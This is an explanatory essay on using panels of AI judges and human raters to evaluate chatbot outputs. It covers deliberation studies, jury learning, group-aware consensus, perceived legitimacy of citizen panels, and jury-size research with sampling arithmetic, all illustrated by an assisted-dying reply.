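Wang and colleagues never show the moderator the problem or the solution, because they wanted to keep it from forming its own opinion and then silencing judges who disagreed. They did not test whether this works.

The researchers tested the panels on 200 competition-problem solutions in which human annotators had marked the faulty steps. The scores below combine the share of faulty steps a panel caught with the share of sound steps it did not flag, and a perfect score is 100.

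| Panel | Best member alone | Consolidation | Deliberation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five strong models, including GPT-5.4 | 83.9 | 83.2 | 84.4 |
| The same panel without GPT-5.4 | 73.7 | 81.3 | 81.7 |
| Five large open-weight models | 69.4 | 78.8 | 80.2 |
| Five small or medium open-weight models | 65.4 | 79.3 | 80.8 |

Panels of weaker models gained the most, while the strongest panel gained almost nothing because GPT-5.4 determined its verdict. The panel's score stayed between 84.4 and 84.7 as the researchers cut it from five members to two. A panel of the other four models scored eight points higher than the best of them did alone.

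Much of this improvement came from pooling what the judges had found on their own. One judge would often spot an error that the others missed, so a majority vote on each step threw away many correct findings and scored roughly 9 to 26 points lower than deliberation. Keeping every error that any judge listed captured most of the gain. Deliberation beat that method in four of six panels and did worse in the other two. It also led consolidation by at most 1.5 points in the table, where each panel's score is uncertain by about plus or minus three points.

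Deliberation can still be affordable. A panel of three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, scored 82.3 after deliberating and cost $12.35 for all 200 solutions. With consolidation instead, it scored 80.3 and cost $6.50. Claude Opus 4.6, judging alone, scored 73.7 and cost $79.13. Changing the moderator shifted the scores of the two open-weight panels by 2.6 to 3.7 points under deliberation and by more than six under consolidation.

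The panel's reasons were useful in themselves. In a separate experiment, a model retried 877 solutions in which a panel had found errors. It got 71.2% right when it was told only which steps the panel had flagged, and 76.2% when it was also given the panel's explanations and severity ratings. Wang and colleagues did not check whether the explanations were accurate, but they contained concrete claims that someone could check.

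A mathematical step is either valid or not, so a judge who disputes an alleged error can go back to the solution and show why. But judges of the assisted-dying reply might all agree that it presents assisted dying as a normal choice and still disagree about whether that is a fault.

### Reasons or numbers

The case for discussion holds on contested outputs only if members change their minds because of the reasons they hear, not because they are outnumbered. Their motive matters less on a factual question, where following a majority that is usually right improves accuracy. If the dissenters on the assisted-dying reply give in without being persuaded, the panel only looks more united than the public is. Proskauer quotes a model instruction for federal civil juries against deciding something "simply because other jurors think it is right".

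The final verdicts don't show whether jurors follow that advice. The initial majority would usually win whether its members had the better arguments or wore everyone else down. Proskauer's article states, without giving a source, that minority jurors tend to switch only when convinced. Schwartzberg reads psychological studies as showing that lone holdouts give in to peer pressure. Convergence of opinion is just as ambiguous. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) found that discussion narrowed the gap between the most extreme opinions in a group, most of all when members had first reflected on the issue with an AI's help. Better preparation may have made them more open to good arguments, but a narrower gap alone can't establish that.

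A more direct test is to show some members only the others' answers and let the rest talk. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, did this by having groups of three small models from different companies estimate how many disks were in a jar. Seeing the others' numbers made the models more accurate, and discussing the question helped more. The groups' agreed estimates had a squared error about 16% lower than the average of their members' first estimates. But the discussions ran for up to ten rounds of messages that averaged seven words, while the models that saw only numbers revised once, so some of the advantage may have come from the extra chances to revise.

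The same models also rated 100 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Discussion brought their ratings closer to the human reviewers' decisions, which are at least partly a matter of judgment. The researchers then told each model that it could privately give any rating, and for 82 of the papers the models kept exactly the agreed value. They may have been persuaded, or they may have just repeated the agreed number.

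Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues found that copies of a single model gained nothing from discussion, whereas Wang and colleagues found that a panel of three gpt-oss-120b copies scored 13 points above its best member. The results may differ because the studies used different baselines. Wang and colleagues compared the panel with one judge, so their figure includes the benefit of pooling three lists of errors. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues compared discussion with the average of independent answers, which already includes the benefit of pooling.

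Carro and colleagues studied weaker models that watched a debate and then discussed it. In panels of similar models, minorities with the right answer abandoned it more often than minorities with the wrong answer corrected theirs, even when the correct minority had been more confident. In diverse panels, minorities with the wrong answer were the ones that switched more often.

A developer could run a similar test on the assisted-dying reply. Some panel members would see the nurse's objection without learning how many people shared it, others would see the vote count without any reasons, and all would then vote again in private. If the objection led people to reconsider even when most of the panel had approved the reply, and the count alone did not, that would be good evidence that reasons had persuaded them.

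## The case for representing disagreement about values

A panel member who believes that helping someone to die is always wrong can understand every argument for the reply about assisted dying and still reject it. More discussion may not settle the disagreement, and adding raters won't, because nobody has made a mistake. If the developer records "acceptable" as the correct label because 60% of the panel said so, it has taken a side in a moral dispute, perhaps without noticing.

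Two remedies are common. The developer can still issue a single verdict but openly choose whose views count toward it, or it can publish how the panel divided.

### How a majority label picks a winner

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) describe how a model comes to predict the largest group's opinion. A majority vote on each item removes the dissenting labels before training. Keeping every label doesn't solve the problem, because training minimizes the model's average error, which favors predicting the largest group's labels. The model can then fit some people much worse than others. When the researchers trained a standard classifier to score the toxicity of online comments from 0 to 4, its predictions differed from individual Asian raters' scores by 0.83 points on average and from individual Black raters' scores by 1.12.

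A majority label can also make a model look better than it is. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work on a toxicity classifier that scored 0.95 on a common measure of accuracy, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its score fell to 0.73 when the calculation included labels that disagreed with the majority.

People can disagree about values even when they use the same words. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) examined PRISM, a dataset of people's preferences about AI. Everyone seemed to want truthfulness, but people differed on what makes a statement true. They disagreed openly about safety restrictions and how human a chatbot should seem. Raters scoring the assisted-dying reply for "truthfulness" could be answering different questions, as with "acceptable".

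Still, Zhang and colleagues found that many dissenting labels reflect things like a reply's length or an unclear prompt rather than values. A developer that treats every dissent as a minority viewpoint will preserve a lot of noise, so it needs some evidence that raters would stand by their labels.

### Jury learning

Gordon and colleagues designed jury learning so that a developer would have to state whose views decide a verdict. The "jury" is a simulated panel of people who labeled the training data. It works in four steps:

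1. The developer allots seats, twelve by default, using any characteristic that the dataset records about its raters. It might ask for six women and six men, or for four Black women among the twelve. It can also pick individual raters.
2. A model predicts how each rater in the dataset would label the new item.
3. The system fills the seats at random with raters who match the description and combines their predicted labels, by majority for yes-or-no judgments or by averaging for scores. It repeats this many times with different raters; the researchers used 100 samples in their tests.
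4. The system reports the median result, how often the sampled panels came out differently, and how each simulated member voted.

The model predicts each rater's label much as a film service predicts what a subscriber will enjoy. One part, a language model trained on tweets, represents the text of the comment. Another part, borrowed from recommender systems, learns a numerical profile of each rater and each group. The task is harder than recommending films because no rater in the data has seen the new comment, so the model has to rely on how each person labeled similar ones. Taking the median protects the verdict from a few bad predictions, but not from an error that affects most of them.

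The researchers used a public dataset of 107,620 social media comments. Five people from a pool of 17,280 raters labeled each comment, and the raters also gave their gender, race, politics, education and other details. With the labels reduced to toxic or not toxic, two raters of the same comment disagreed 35.9% of the time.

| Average error in points, on the scale from 0 to 4 | Standard classifier | Jury learning |
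| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual raters | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Black raters | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Asian raters | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Average score of a ten-person panel | 0.41 | 0.27 |

A version given each rater's groups but not their identity had an error of 0.81 for individual raters. Group membership therefore helped a little, but most of the improvement came from learning how particular people differ from others in their groups. The model was also better at predicting the average of ten actual raters, so a developer doesn't have to give up accuracy to model raters separately. An error of 0.27 still matters when the average is near the cutoff for toxicity. The researchers counted a comment as toxic if it scored 1 or higher, so the model could easily classify a comment as toxic when the panel's true average is 0.9.

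### How a seat allocation can flip a verdict

Suppose a quarter of the public is religious, and 15% of religious people accept the assisted-dying reply, compared with 75% of everyone else. Overall, 0.25 × 15% + 0.75 × 75% = 60% accept it, as in the running example. A developer sets up a simulated panel with twelve seats and requires at least seven votes to accept the reply. If the model predicts each rater correctly, the results are as follows.

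| Seats for religious raters | Seats for others | Average share accepting | Sampled panels that accept | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 9 | 60% | 70% | Acceptable |
| 6 | 6 | 45% | 21% | Not acceptable |

Each person's opinion is the same in both rows. The first allocation copies the population and the second gives the two groups equal weight, and both are easy to defend as fair. The column showing how many sampled panels accept the reply shows that even the first allocation produces a different verdict in three panels out of ten.

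Jury learning can also search for the smallest change in seats that would reverse a verdict. If p<sub>k</sub> is the current number of seats for group *k* and p\*<sub>k</sub> is the number after the change, the system minimizes

Σ (p<sub>k</sub> − p\*<sub>k</sub>)²

while keeping the total at twelve and requiring the panel's average to cross the threshold. In the example, giving one more seat to religious raters lowers average acceptance from 60% to 55%, two lower it to exactly 50%, and three to 45%. It thus takes three seats to push acceptance below half. If one seat had been enough, the developer would have good reason to look at the reply again before relying on the verdict.

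### What moderators chose, and who should choose

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities on Reddit and Discord to compose panels for a hypothetical social network, and analyzed 16 of those panels. The moderators could allot seats by gender, race and political affiliation. Thirteen said they aimed for diversity or equal representation, and ten gave priority to groups that the sample comments targeted. The raters behind the original dataset were 74% White. Compared with those raters, the moderators' panels had 2.9 times the share of non-White members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members.

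On average, these panels gave a different verdict from the standard classifier on 13.6% of comments. Raters had disagreed more about the comments whose verdicts changed (46.4% of pairs of ratings) than about the others (37.2%), as one would expect if the panels mattered most on contested comments. But jury learning is also a different and more accurate model than the classifier, so some verdicts may have changed for that reason rather than because of who sat on the panel.

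Later systems predict individual raters better. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) introduced DEM-MoE, a model that matched or beat jury learning on every dataset tested and trained about twice as fast. The gains were largest on a set of safety ratings where raters often disagreed.

Even with better predictions, a developer still has to decide how to allot the seats. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could leave out a relevant group, by accident or on purpose, and that choosing racist panel members would produce a racist classifier. They also worry that a company could use the panel to avoid taking a position and then escape blame for the result. They recommend that the company publish the panel's composition and let outsiders try other allocations, so that people can object to a panel much as lawyers in American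 courts can object when the other side removes jurors for an impermissible reason.

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) distinguishes deciding which values an AI system should follow from building those values in. RLHF is a technique for building values in, and either experts or the affected public could decide what data goes into it. The same is true of jury learning. It carries out a choice about whose views count, but a developer still needs an acceptable way to make that choice.

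A simulated panel also lacks the authority of a real one, because no rater in jury learning sees the new item or agrees to decide it. Its verdict is useful evidence about opinion, but a developer could not honestly tell the public that citizens had decided the case.

One way to avoid allotting seats by hand is to find the groups from the votes themselves. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. The researchers then ranked each proposed rule *s* by its group-aware consensus,

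GAC(s) = Π P(agree | g, s),

which multiplies together the estimated chance of agreement in each group *g*. They used the highest-ranked rules to train a model. If the two groups in the assisted-dying example voted on a rule permitting the reply, it would score 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.11, despite having 60% support overall. The cutoff was about 0.72, which two equally favorable groups reach only with about 85% support in each. The method protects a minority from rules it strongly opposes. It also leaves out the questions on which the groups split, and users will ask the chatbot about those anyway.

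### Publishing the split

A developer can instead report that 60% of the panel accepted the reply. Unlike a single label, this figure lets people who use the evaluation tell the reply apart from one that 95% accepted. A hospital that offers the chatbot to patients could insist on 90% acceptance, while a company running a general-purpose chatbot might settle for a majority. A developer could also send closely divided replies back for rewriting.

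Publishing results by group lets users reweight them for another population. In a country where half the public is religious, the figures in the example would give 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 75% = 45% acceptance, so the label "acceptable" would no longer match majority opinion. This assumes that religious people there think like religious people in the original sample, which a careful user would check with new ratings.

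*GrandJury* (Cho, 2025) proposes a way to record disagreement among raters. Before voting, raters see public instructions that explain what they are judging and how. The system stores every vote with the time, a pseudonym for the rater and the instructions that applied. Anyone with access to the data can see how votes are distributed and whether opinion has shifted.

GrandJury also computes a running score that gives recent votes more weight:

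S<sub>t</sub> = α S<sub>t−1</sub> + (1 − α) v<sub>t</sub>, with α = e<sup>−λΔt</sup>.

S<sub>t−1</sub> is the old score, v<sub>t</sub> is the average of the new votes, Δt is the time since the last update, and λ is a constant that sets how quickly old votes lose influence. Suppose the assisted-dying reply has a score of 0.60, and three days later 80% of a new group of raters accept it. With λ = 0.1 per day, the weight on the old score, α, is 0.74, and the new score is 0.74 × 0.60 + 0.26 × 0.80 = 0.65. The score could have risen because opinion changed or because the new raters came from different groups. Because the score is an average, it doesn't show how the votes were split, so a user who cares about disagreement needs the stored votes.

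GrandJury draws attention to disagreement by flagging any item whose votes have a variance above a threshold. Cho mentions two possible thresholds, 0.5 and 0.05. The higher one would never flag anything, because the variance of votes between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.25. With yes-or-no votes, the lower one flags every item on which the minority is larger than about 5%. It would flag the 60/40 split, which has a variance of 0.24, whether the split came from disagreement about values or from unclear instructions and raters who were half guessing. A developer could use the flag to find the split but would need the raters' reasons to explain it.

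No results yet show how well the protocol works. Cho released 149 jokes by 31 models for others to judge, without any human votes. An optional feature that weights raters by reputation could undermine the protocol's purpose if raters lose reputation by disagreeing with the majority.

Gordon and colleagues raise a more basic objection to relying on distributions. A content filter must remove a comment or leave it up, and knowing that 60% of people would call it toxic doesn't tell the developer which to do. A chatbot also has to give some response, even if it's a refusal, to a seriously ill person who asks about assisted dying. It has more options than a filter, and could explain the law and suggest a doctor but leave out the sentence that describes assisted dying as a choice some people reasonably make. If raters had marked the parts they objected to, their reasons could point to such a compromise.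 But some people who agree with that sentence might see the omission as a judgment against them, and the developer would still have to pick a version.

### Do people accept a citizen panel's verdict?

If somebody must decide, the 40% on the losing side need a reason to accept the result. A common argument for citizen panels is that people will accept an unwelcome decision more readily from members of the public than from a company or its software. Most of the evidence comes from studies of social media moderation that asked people whom they would trust to decide.

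Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, expected people to see digital juries of ordinary Facebook users as the most legitimate process. They started with 58 posts that might break Facebook's rules on violence, hate speech or misinformation and used a preliminary survey to select nine that divided opinion. Then 93 American Facebook users each saw four decisions to remove a post or leave it up. The researchers attributed one each to a paid contractor, an algorithm, an expert panel and a digital jury. They had actually chosen the decisions at random, and told participants this only afterwards.

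Participants compared the processes directly and answered five questions about each decision, including whether the process was fair, whether they trusted it and whether Facebook should keep using it. The combined score for the five questions could vary by 20 points. Expert panels scored 1.68 points higher than digital juries and 1.81 points higher than algorithms. The other differences, including the one between experts and contractors, were too uncertain to support a conclusion.

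| Process | Most trustworthy | Least trustworthy | Most impartial | Least impartial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert panel | 41% | 9% | 28% | 8% |
| Algorithm | 30% | 34% | 51% | 13% |
| Digital jury | 28% | 27% | 18% | 36% |
| Paid contractor | 14% | 35% | 9% | 46% |

About 30% of participants expected digital jurors to impose their own views, and 26% thought Facebook would not vet them carefully enough. One objected that the jurors "could be just about anybody". A quarter of participants mentioned the experts' training and knowledge. Few gave independence from Facebook as a reason for preferring either kind of panel, although the researchers had expected it to matter. But 42% said in some form that a group is more trustworthy or impartial than a single moderator, which favors panels of any kind.

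Whether participants agreed with a decision mattered much more than who had made it. The score differed by about 7.4 points between complete disagreement and complete agreement, more than four times the gap between experts and digital juries. Pan and colleagues found no clear evidence that any of the four processes weakened this effect. For the assisted-dying reply, this suggests that many of the 40% would be unhappy with a verdict of "acceptable" whoever delivered it.

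The experiment was a fairly weak test of citizen panels, because participants read only a short description of each process and the posts came from areas where expertise seems relevant. The assisted-dying reply has less obvious experts. A lawyer can check its legal statements and a doctor its medical ones, but neither has special authority to say whether assisted dying is a reasonable choice. Ethicists know the arguments well but also disagree with each other.

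### Making a citizen panel more acceptable

*Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* (Martel, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment that tested whether a better-designed citizen panel would do as well as experts. The 3,000 American participants each rated 20 hypothetical ways of deciding whether online content is harmfully misleading. The researchers told them to suppose they disagreed with the decision, since that is when acceptance matters most. The descriptions of citizen panels varied in membership, size, whether members had passed a test of news knowledge and reasoning, and whether they discussed the content.

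| Who decides | Average rating (1 to 7) |
| --- | --- |
| Three subject experts, with discussion | 4.3 |
| Three subject experts, no discussion | 4.2 |
| Thirty citizens from a nationally representative pool, with test and discussion | 4.2 |
| Thirty citizens with balanced politics, with test and discussion | 4.2 |
| Three citizens with balanced politics, no test or discussion | 3.6 |
| Three citizens from a nationally representative pool, no test or discussion | 3.4 |
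| Three users of the platform, no test or discussion | 3.2 |
| Computer algorithm | 3.0 |
| Head of the social media company | 2.8 |
| Coin flip | 2.8 |

Small panels of ordinary users again did much worse than experts, but representative or politically balanced panels closed most of the gap when they had thirty members, a knowledge test and discussion. Increasing their size to 3,000 brought no further benefit. When participants chose between two options, they picked these citizen panels about as often as the best expert panel. The comparison somewhat favors the citizens, since every expert panel had only three members.

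Democrats still preferred the best expert panel to the best citizen panel, Republicans preferred the citizen panel, and independents rated the two about equally. An average can hide disagreement about who should judge as well as about the reply. A mixed arrangement might satisfy more people. Pan and colleagues suggest that experts could write the rules, hear appeals, or help a citizen panel discuss a case.

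The low rating for the head of the company is relevant to AI developers, which usually make the final decision themselves. But participants rated imaginary panels on a question that is at least partly factual. Neither experiment tested decisions about a chatbot's answers to moral questions, where people may care less about expertise and more about whether the panel includes anyone like them.

### Showing the losing side how others voted

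Publishing the split might help people accept a verdict. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this in *AI and Collective Decisions*, with 181 Americans and three proposals about work, such as a $30 minimum wage. Participants voted and were always told that the decision had gone against them. Before seeing the result, some explored a chart of other people's positions, which a language model had predicted from interviews. They had to open the profiles of three people with different views and could listen to recordings of those people describing their lives and reasons.

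People who used the chart trusted the outcome more, by 0.71 standard deviations, and reported understanding the decision better, by 0.77. Their support for the proposals hardly changed, so they seem to have become more accepting of the decision without changing their minds. Their willingness to comply rose by 0.34, but this effect was less certain. Because the chart came with personal stories, we cannot tell from this experiment whether a statement such as "60% accepted this reply" would help on its own.

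The benefit also depended on earlier involvement. Participants who had given a 45-minute interview about their own experiences a week before felt more heard, but seeing the chart raised their trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that they felt more invested and so took the loss harder. Asking people for their views and then overruling them may do harm that a developer would not see if it surveyed only people it had not consulted.

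A study of AI behavior gives another reason not to let experts stand in for the public. In *Aligning AI with Public Values*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2025) asked 114 Americans how a language model should describe a video of a presidential debate. The participants discussed the question with a chatbot and with one another, then voted on changes to the model. Their first choice was more specific facts. The researchers separately interviewed ten journalists and media specialists, who put more emphasis on emotion and storytelling and thought the model's summary had missed the drama of the debate.

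Participants rated the political equality of the process about 0.8 points higher on a five-point scale when everyone had the same voting power than when a fifth of them held 80% of it. Most were satisfied with the process, but some doubted that a developer would act on the results and wanted government rules to require it. These doubts are reasonable. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research, notes that major AI companies have explored democratic methods but do not seem to have adopted them meaningfully, and that they have little incentive to give up control of their models.

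## How panel size affects representation and reliability

Publishing how a panel divided helps only if the panel includes people who disagree. In the assisted-dying example, a quarter of the public is religious, and most of that group rejects the reply. A random panel of three has no religious member 42% of the time, so it will often miss the main objection. A larger panel is less likely to miss it, but every extra rater costs money. American courts have argued over a similar trade-off since 1970, and the dispute led psychologists to compare juries of six and twelve.

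### How jury size became an empirical question

In *Williams v. Florida* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a six-person jury was constitutional. Florida used six jurors in all but capital cases, and the defendant had asked for twelve. The Court called the number twelve a "historical accident" and reasoned that a smaller jury was acceptable if it could still represent the community, deliberate properly, protect members in the minority from undue pressure, and find facts reliably. It saw no "discernible difference" between the results reached by juries of the two sizes.

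This made jury size a question for research, but almost no research existed yet. Smith and Saks (2008), in *In Honor of Walter O. Weyrauch*, reviewed the six sources the Court cited on verdicts. One gave a judge's impressions of trials with five jurors. Another reported the views of a clerk and three lawyers on 43 civil cases, and a third summarized that report. The others were an announcement of a future test, an article about saving money, and a quotation of somebody's speculation.

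Eight years later, in *Ballew v. Georgia*, the Court unanimously rejected juries of five. Justice Blackmun reviewed the studies published since *Williams*, but nearly all of them compared six jurors with twelve, so the evidence he used against juries of five was mostly evidence against juries of six, which the Court continued to allow. Justice Powell wrote only that "a line has to be drawn somewhere".

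In June 2026 the Court agreed to reconsider the question in the case of Hamed Kian, a Florida chiropractor whom a six-person jury had convicted of practicing with a suspended license. Florida and five other states use such juries in at least some criminal trials, according to WUSF's *Supreme Court will decide Florida chiropractor's case involving six-person juries* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's Office, in its *Brief in Opposition* (2026), relied on *Williams* as a precedent more than half a century old. As of early December 2026 the Court has not heard the case. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Hamed Kian, Petitioner v. Florida* (2026) lists oral argument for January 13, 2027.

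Twelve scholars, including Calabresi and Diamond, have asked the Court to overrule *Williams*. In *Brief as Amici Curiae in Support of Petitioner*, they argue that six-person juries do worse on every function the Court named. Several of them did the research they cite, so they know it well, but they are arguing for one side.

### Who gets a seat

Their clearest evidence is arithmetic. If a group makes up a share *q* of the population, a random panel of *n* people includes at least one of its members with probability

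1 − (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>.

If a group is 10% of the population, each randomly chosen person has a 0.9 chance of not belonging to it. The chance that a panel of twelve has no one from the group is 0.9<sup>12</sup> = 0.28, so 72% of such panels include at least one member. For a panel of six, the chance of having no one from the group is 0.9<sup>6</sup> = 0.53, so only 47% include a member.

| Group's share of the population | Panel of 3 | Panel of 6 | Panel of 12 | Panel of 24 |
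| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 14% | 26% | 46% | 71% |
| 10% | 27% | 47% | 72% | 92% |
| 25% | 58% | 82% | 97% | 99.9% |

Each extra seat improves representation less than the one before. Expanding a panel from six members to twelve raises the chance that the 10% group has at least one member by 25 percentage points, expanding it from twelve to eighteen adds 13, and expanding it from eighteen to 24 adds seven. The group has at least two members on 34% of panels of twelve but only 11% of panels of six. This matters if panel members discuss the case, because dissenters resist pressure better with an ally.

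The members of a group may share an opinion rather than a race or religion. If 10% of the public has a particular objection to the assisted-dying reply, more than half of random six-person panels will include nobody who holds it.

Random selection gives a group that makes up 10% of the population about 10% of all jury seats, whatever the size of the jury. Cutting juries from twelve people to six changes how those seats are spread. More juries have no member of the group, and when a jury has one, that person makes up a sixth of it instead of a twelfth. Calabresi and colleagues slightly misdescribe this effect when they write that halving the jury would not change the overall number of Black jurors relative to White ones in a population split 50/50, but that representation can fall dramatically in a less even population.

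Real juries are not random samples, because judges and lawyers excuse some candidates. In a study published in 2009, Diamond and others therefore examined 277 civil trials in Cook County, Illinois. Calabresi and colleagues report how many juries had no Black or Hispanic member. Black people made up 25.0% of the candidates and Hispanic people 8.1%. Applying the formula to those shares gives the figures expected from chance alone.

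| | Six jurors, observed | Six jurors, by chance | Twelve jurors, observed | Twelve jurors, by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No Black juror | 28.1% | 17.8% | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| No Hispanic juror | 66.3% | 60.2% | 40.4% | 36.3% |

The observed figures follow the predicted pattern, so jury selection did not cancel out the effect of jury size. Lawyers' challenges without a stated reason affected representation much less than size did. Six-person juries had no Black jurors even more often than chance predicts, perhaps because the racial mix of candidates varied from trial to trial or because of the excusals. These were ordinary trials, and the cases that went to six jurors may have differed from those that went to twelve.

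### What happens in the jury room

Saks and Marti's *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Jury Size* (1997) combined 17 studies that compared juries of six and twelve. Nine studies used real juries and eight used mock juries, with 2,061 juries and about 15,000 jurors in total. The table gives the results as Smith and Saks later described them, and the deliberation lengths come from Devine and colleagues. In the table, *p* is the probability of a difference at least this large if jury size had no effect.

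| Outcome | Juries of twelve compared with six | How firm the result is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Representation | More likely to include a member of a minority group | The strongest result, which no study contradicted |
| Length of deliberation | 20 minutes longer on average, and 44 minutes longer in studies of real juries | All but one study agreed |
| Recall of evidence | More accurate, both during discussion and when researchers tested jurors afterwards | Only two studies measured it |
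| Hung juries | More frequent | 11 of 15 studies agreed, p < 0.002 |
| Verdicts | Slightly more consistent | Could easily be chance, p = 0.26 |

Saks and Marti found that larger juries "possibly" recall testimony more accurately. Calabresi and colleagues omit "possibly", and one newer study supports them. In 2002, Horowitz and Bordens showed a videotaped civil trial to juries of six and twelve drawn from 567 people eligible for jury service. The larger juries recalled more of the relevant evidence and relied less on irrelevant evidence and statements of opinion. However, Devine and colleagues also list mock-jury research in which size did not affect recall, verdicts or the length of deliberation. Larger juries probably remember more, since twelve people can fill gaps in one another's memories, but the evidence is limited.

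Juries hang partly because they represent minority views. If a tenth of the population would vote to acquit, 53% of random juries of six start out unanimous for conviction, compared with 28% of juries of twelve, so the larger jury more often has disagreement to resolve before it can reach a verdict. Devine and colleagues summarize Saks and Marti's result as twelve-person juries hanging *less* often, but this looks like a slip, because it contradicts Saks and Marti's abstract, Saks's later account and an individual experiment that Devine and colleagues also list. How often a larger panel hangs also depends on its decision rule.

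The result on verdicts matters most for reliability, but it is the weakest. Because nobody knew the correct verdict, Saks and Marti used mock trials that many juries had watched and treated those juries' overall preference as the standard. A jury size counted as more consistent if more of its verdicts matched that standard. Twelve-person juries matched it slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. Calabresi and colleagues don't mention this in their brief, which Saks signed. They cite the meta-analysis on composition, discussion and recall, then use sampling theory to argue that smaller juries return less reliable verdicts. Saks and Smith had already acknowledged in 2008 that the studies could not show that larger juries were more consistent.

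### Why average verdicts can match while small juries vary more

Sampling theory does give good reason to expect less consistency from small panels, and it also explains why researchers have trouble detecting it. Suppose each member of a random panel votes on a reply that a share *p* of the public accepts. On average, the share of the panel that accepts it will be *p*, whether the panel has three members or three hundred. But individual panels will differ from *p*, with a standard deviation of

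√(p(1 − p) / n).

For the assisted-dying reply, which 60% of the public accepts, the share of raters who accept it has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points on a panel of six and 14 on a panel of twelve. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many raters. The earlier figures for majority verdicts covered panels of five and eleven, and the next table adds larger panels. Its last column shows the chance that two separate panels of the same size would reach the same verdict on the reply.

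| Panel size | Standard deviation of the share accepting | Majority accepts | Two panels agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 22 points | 68% | 57% |
| 11 | 15 points | 75% | 63% |
| 21 | 11 points | 83% | 71% |
| 51 | 7 points | 93% | 86% |
| 101 | 5 points | 98% | 96% |

Two panels of five people reach the same verdict only slightly more than half the time. A developer that repeated the exercise with a second panel could easily get the opposite verdict and wrongly conclude that public opinion had changed.

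Comparing average verdicts can hide these effects. Suppose the developer also has a second reply, which only 40% of the public accepts. Panels of five would accept the first reply 68% of the time and the second 32% of the time, while panels of eleven would accept them 75% and 25% of the time. Both sizes have an overall acceptance rate of 50%. Five-person panels go against the majority of the public more often on both replies, but the errors cancel out in the average. The same can happen with conviction rates when some trials lean toward guilt and others toward acquittal.

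Even for a single case, an experiment would need about 630 panels of each size to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 68% and 75% at the usual level of significance. Devine and colleagues note that many mock-jury studies didn't analyze verdicts by jury, often because they had too few juries. The weak result for consistency is therefore compatible with sampling theory but doesn't confirm it.

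Damages awards are easier to study than verdicts because a sum of money carries more information than a yes or no. Calabresi and colleagues quote a 1986 book in which Hans and Vidmar write that more than two-thirds of twelve-person juries would make an award close to the community's average, compared with half of six-person juries. These figures appear to be calculated rather than counted from real awards. If a jury's award is about the average of the amounts its members would choose, and awards follow a bell curve, a range that contains 68% of awards from twelve-person juries contains 52% of those from six-person juries.

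Experiments do support the prediction that smaller juries' damage awards vary more. Smith and Saks describe a 1997 study by Davis and others in which six-person juries gave more variable awards, and Horowitz and Bordens found the same for punitive damages. Davis's smaller juries also gave larger awards on average, which sampling theory does not predict. Saks and Marti had also found this in three studies but could not explain it. Devine and colleagues suspected that Saks and Marti's finding was spurious, because most of the studies of damages had small samples or poor controls. They concluded that six-person juries probably vary more, and that researchers had established little else.

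### The case for smaller juries

Some studies found no difference between six- and twelve-member juries, but that is weak evidence that none exists. The best-documented example is Joan Kessler's *An Empirical Study of Six and Twelve-Member Jury Decision-Making Processes* (1973), which the Supreme Court cited that year when it approved six-person civil juries. Kessler randomly assigned students to eight juries of each size and showed them all the same videotaped injury trial. The six- and twelve-member juries did not differ significantly in their verdicts, length of deliberation or number of issues discussed.

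Diamond (1974), in *A Jury Experiment Reanalyzed*, obtained Kessler's unpublished data and found that the trial was too one-sided to test the effect of jury size. Nearly 80% of the jurors favored the defendant before deliberating. Ten of the sixteen juries already had the five-sixths majority needed for a verdict, three hung, and only three resolved a real disagreement. The experiment also had too few juries. Even if all eight small juries had found for the defendant, the difference would have been significant only if at least five of the eight large juries had found for the plaintiff.

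One well-supported advantage of smaller groups is that members share the talking more equally. In Saks's 1977 experiment, members of six-person juries participated more equally and found their deliberations more satisfying, according to Florida Tech's *Group Decision-Making*. On larger juries, talkative members take up an even greater share of the discussion, and more people stay silent.

How much it matters that some members stay silent depends on whether they have something to add. Diamond points out that a juror may say nothing because someone else has already made the same point, which is more likely on a jury of twelve than on a jury of six. Kessler had reported that jurors in the minority were more active on small juries, where each made 21% of the comments on average, compared with 13% on large ones. But if all jurors spoke equally, each would make 16.7% of the comments on a jury of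 six and 8.3% on a jury of twelve. Relative to those equal shares, minority jurors on the larger juries spoke about 24% more than those on the smaller ones. When juries needed minority votes to reach a verdict, the minority side as a whole made 44% of the comments on juries of six and 41% on juries of twelve. Only six juries needed those votes, so these figures show that Kessler's conclusion was unreliable but don't establish the opposite.

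Cost is the other argument for small juries. The Court in *Ballew* thought the savings from going from six jurors to five were too small to justify the risk. Smith and Saks similarly argue that returning to twelve would add little cost. Florida had 193,268 felony cases in 2004, but only 3,555 noncapital cases (1.8% of the total) went to a jury. A trial also needs a judge, lawyers and witnesses whatever the size of the jury.

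### Choosing a size for a panel of human raters

The sampling arithmetic applies to any random panel, including human raters who vote alone, but not to model judges, which are not a sample of the public. The findings about recall and discussion come from juries that heard hours of testimony, so they are a weaker guide to people judging a few paragraphs they can reread.

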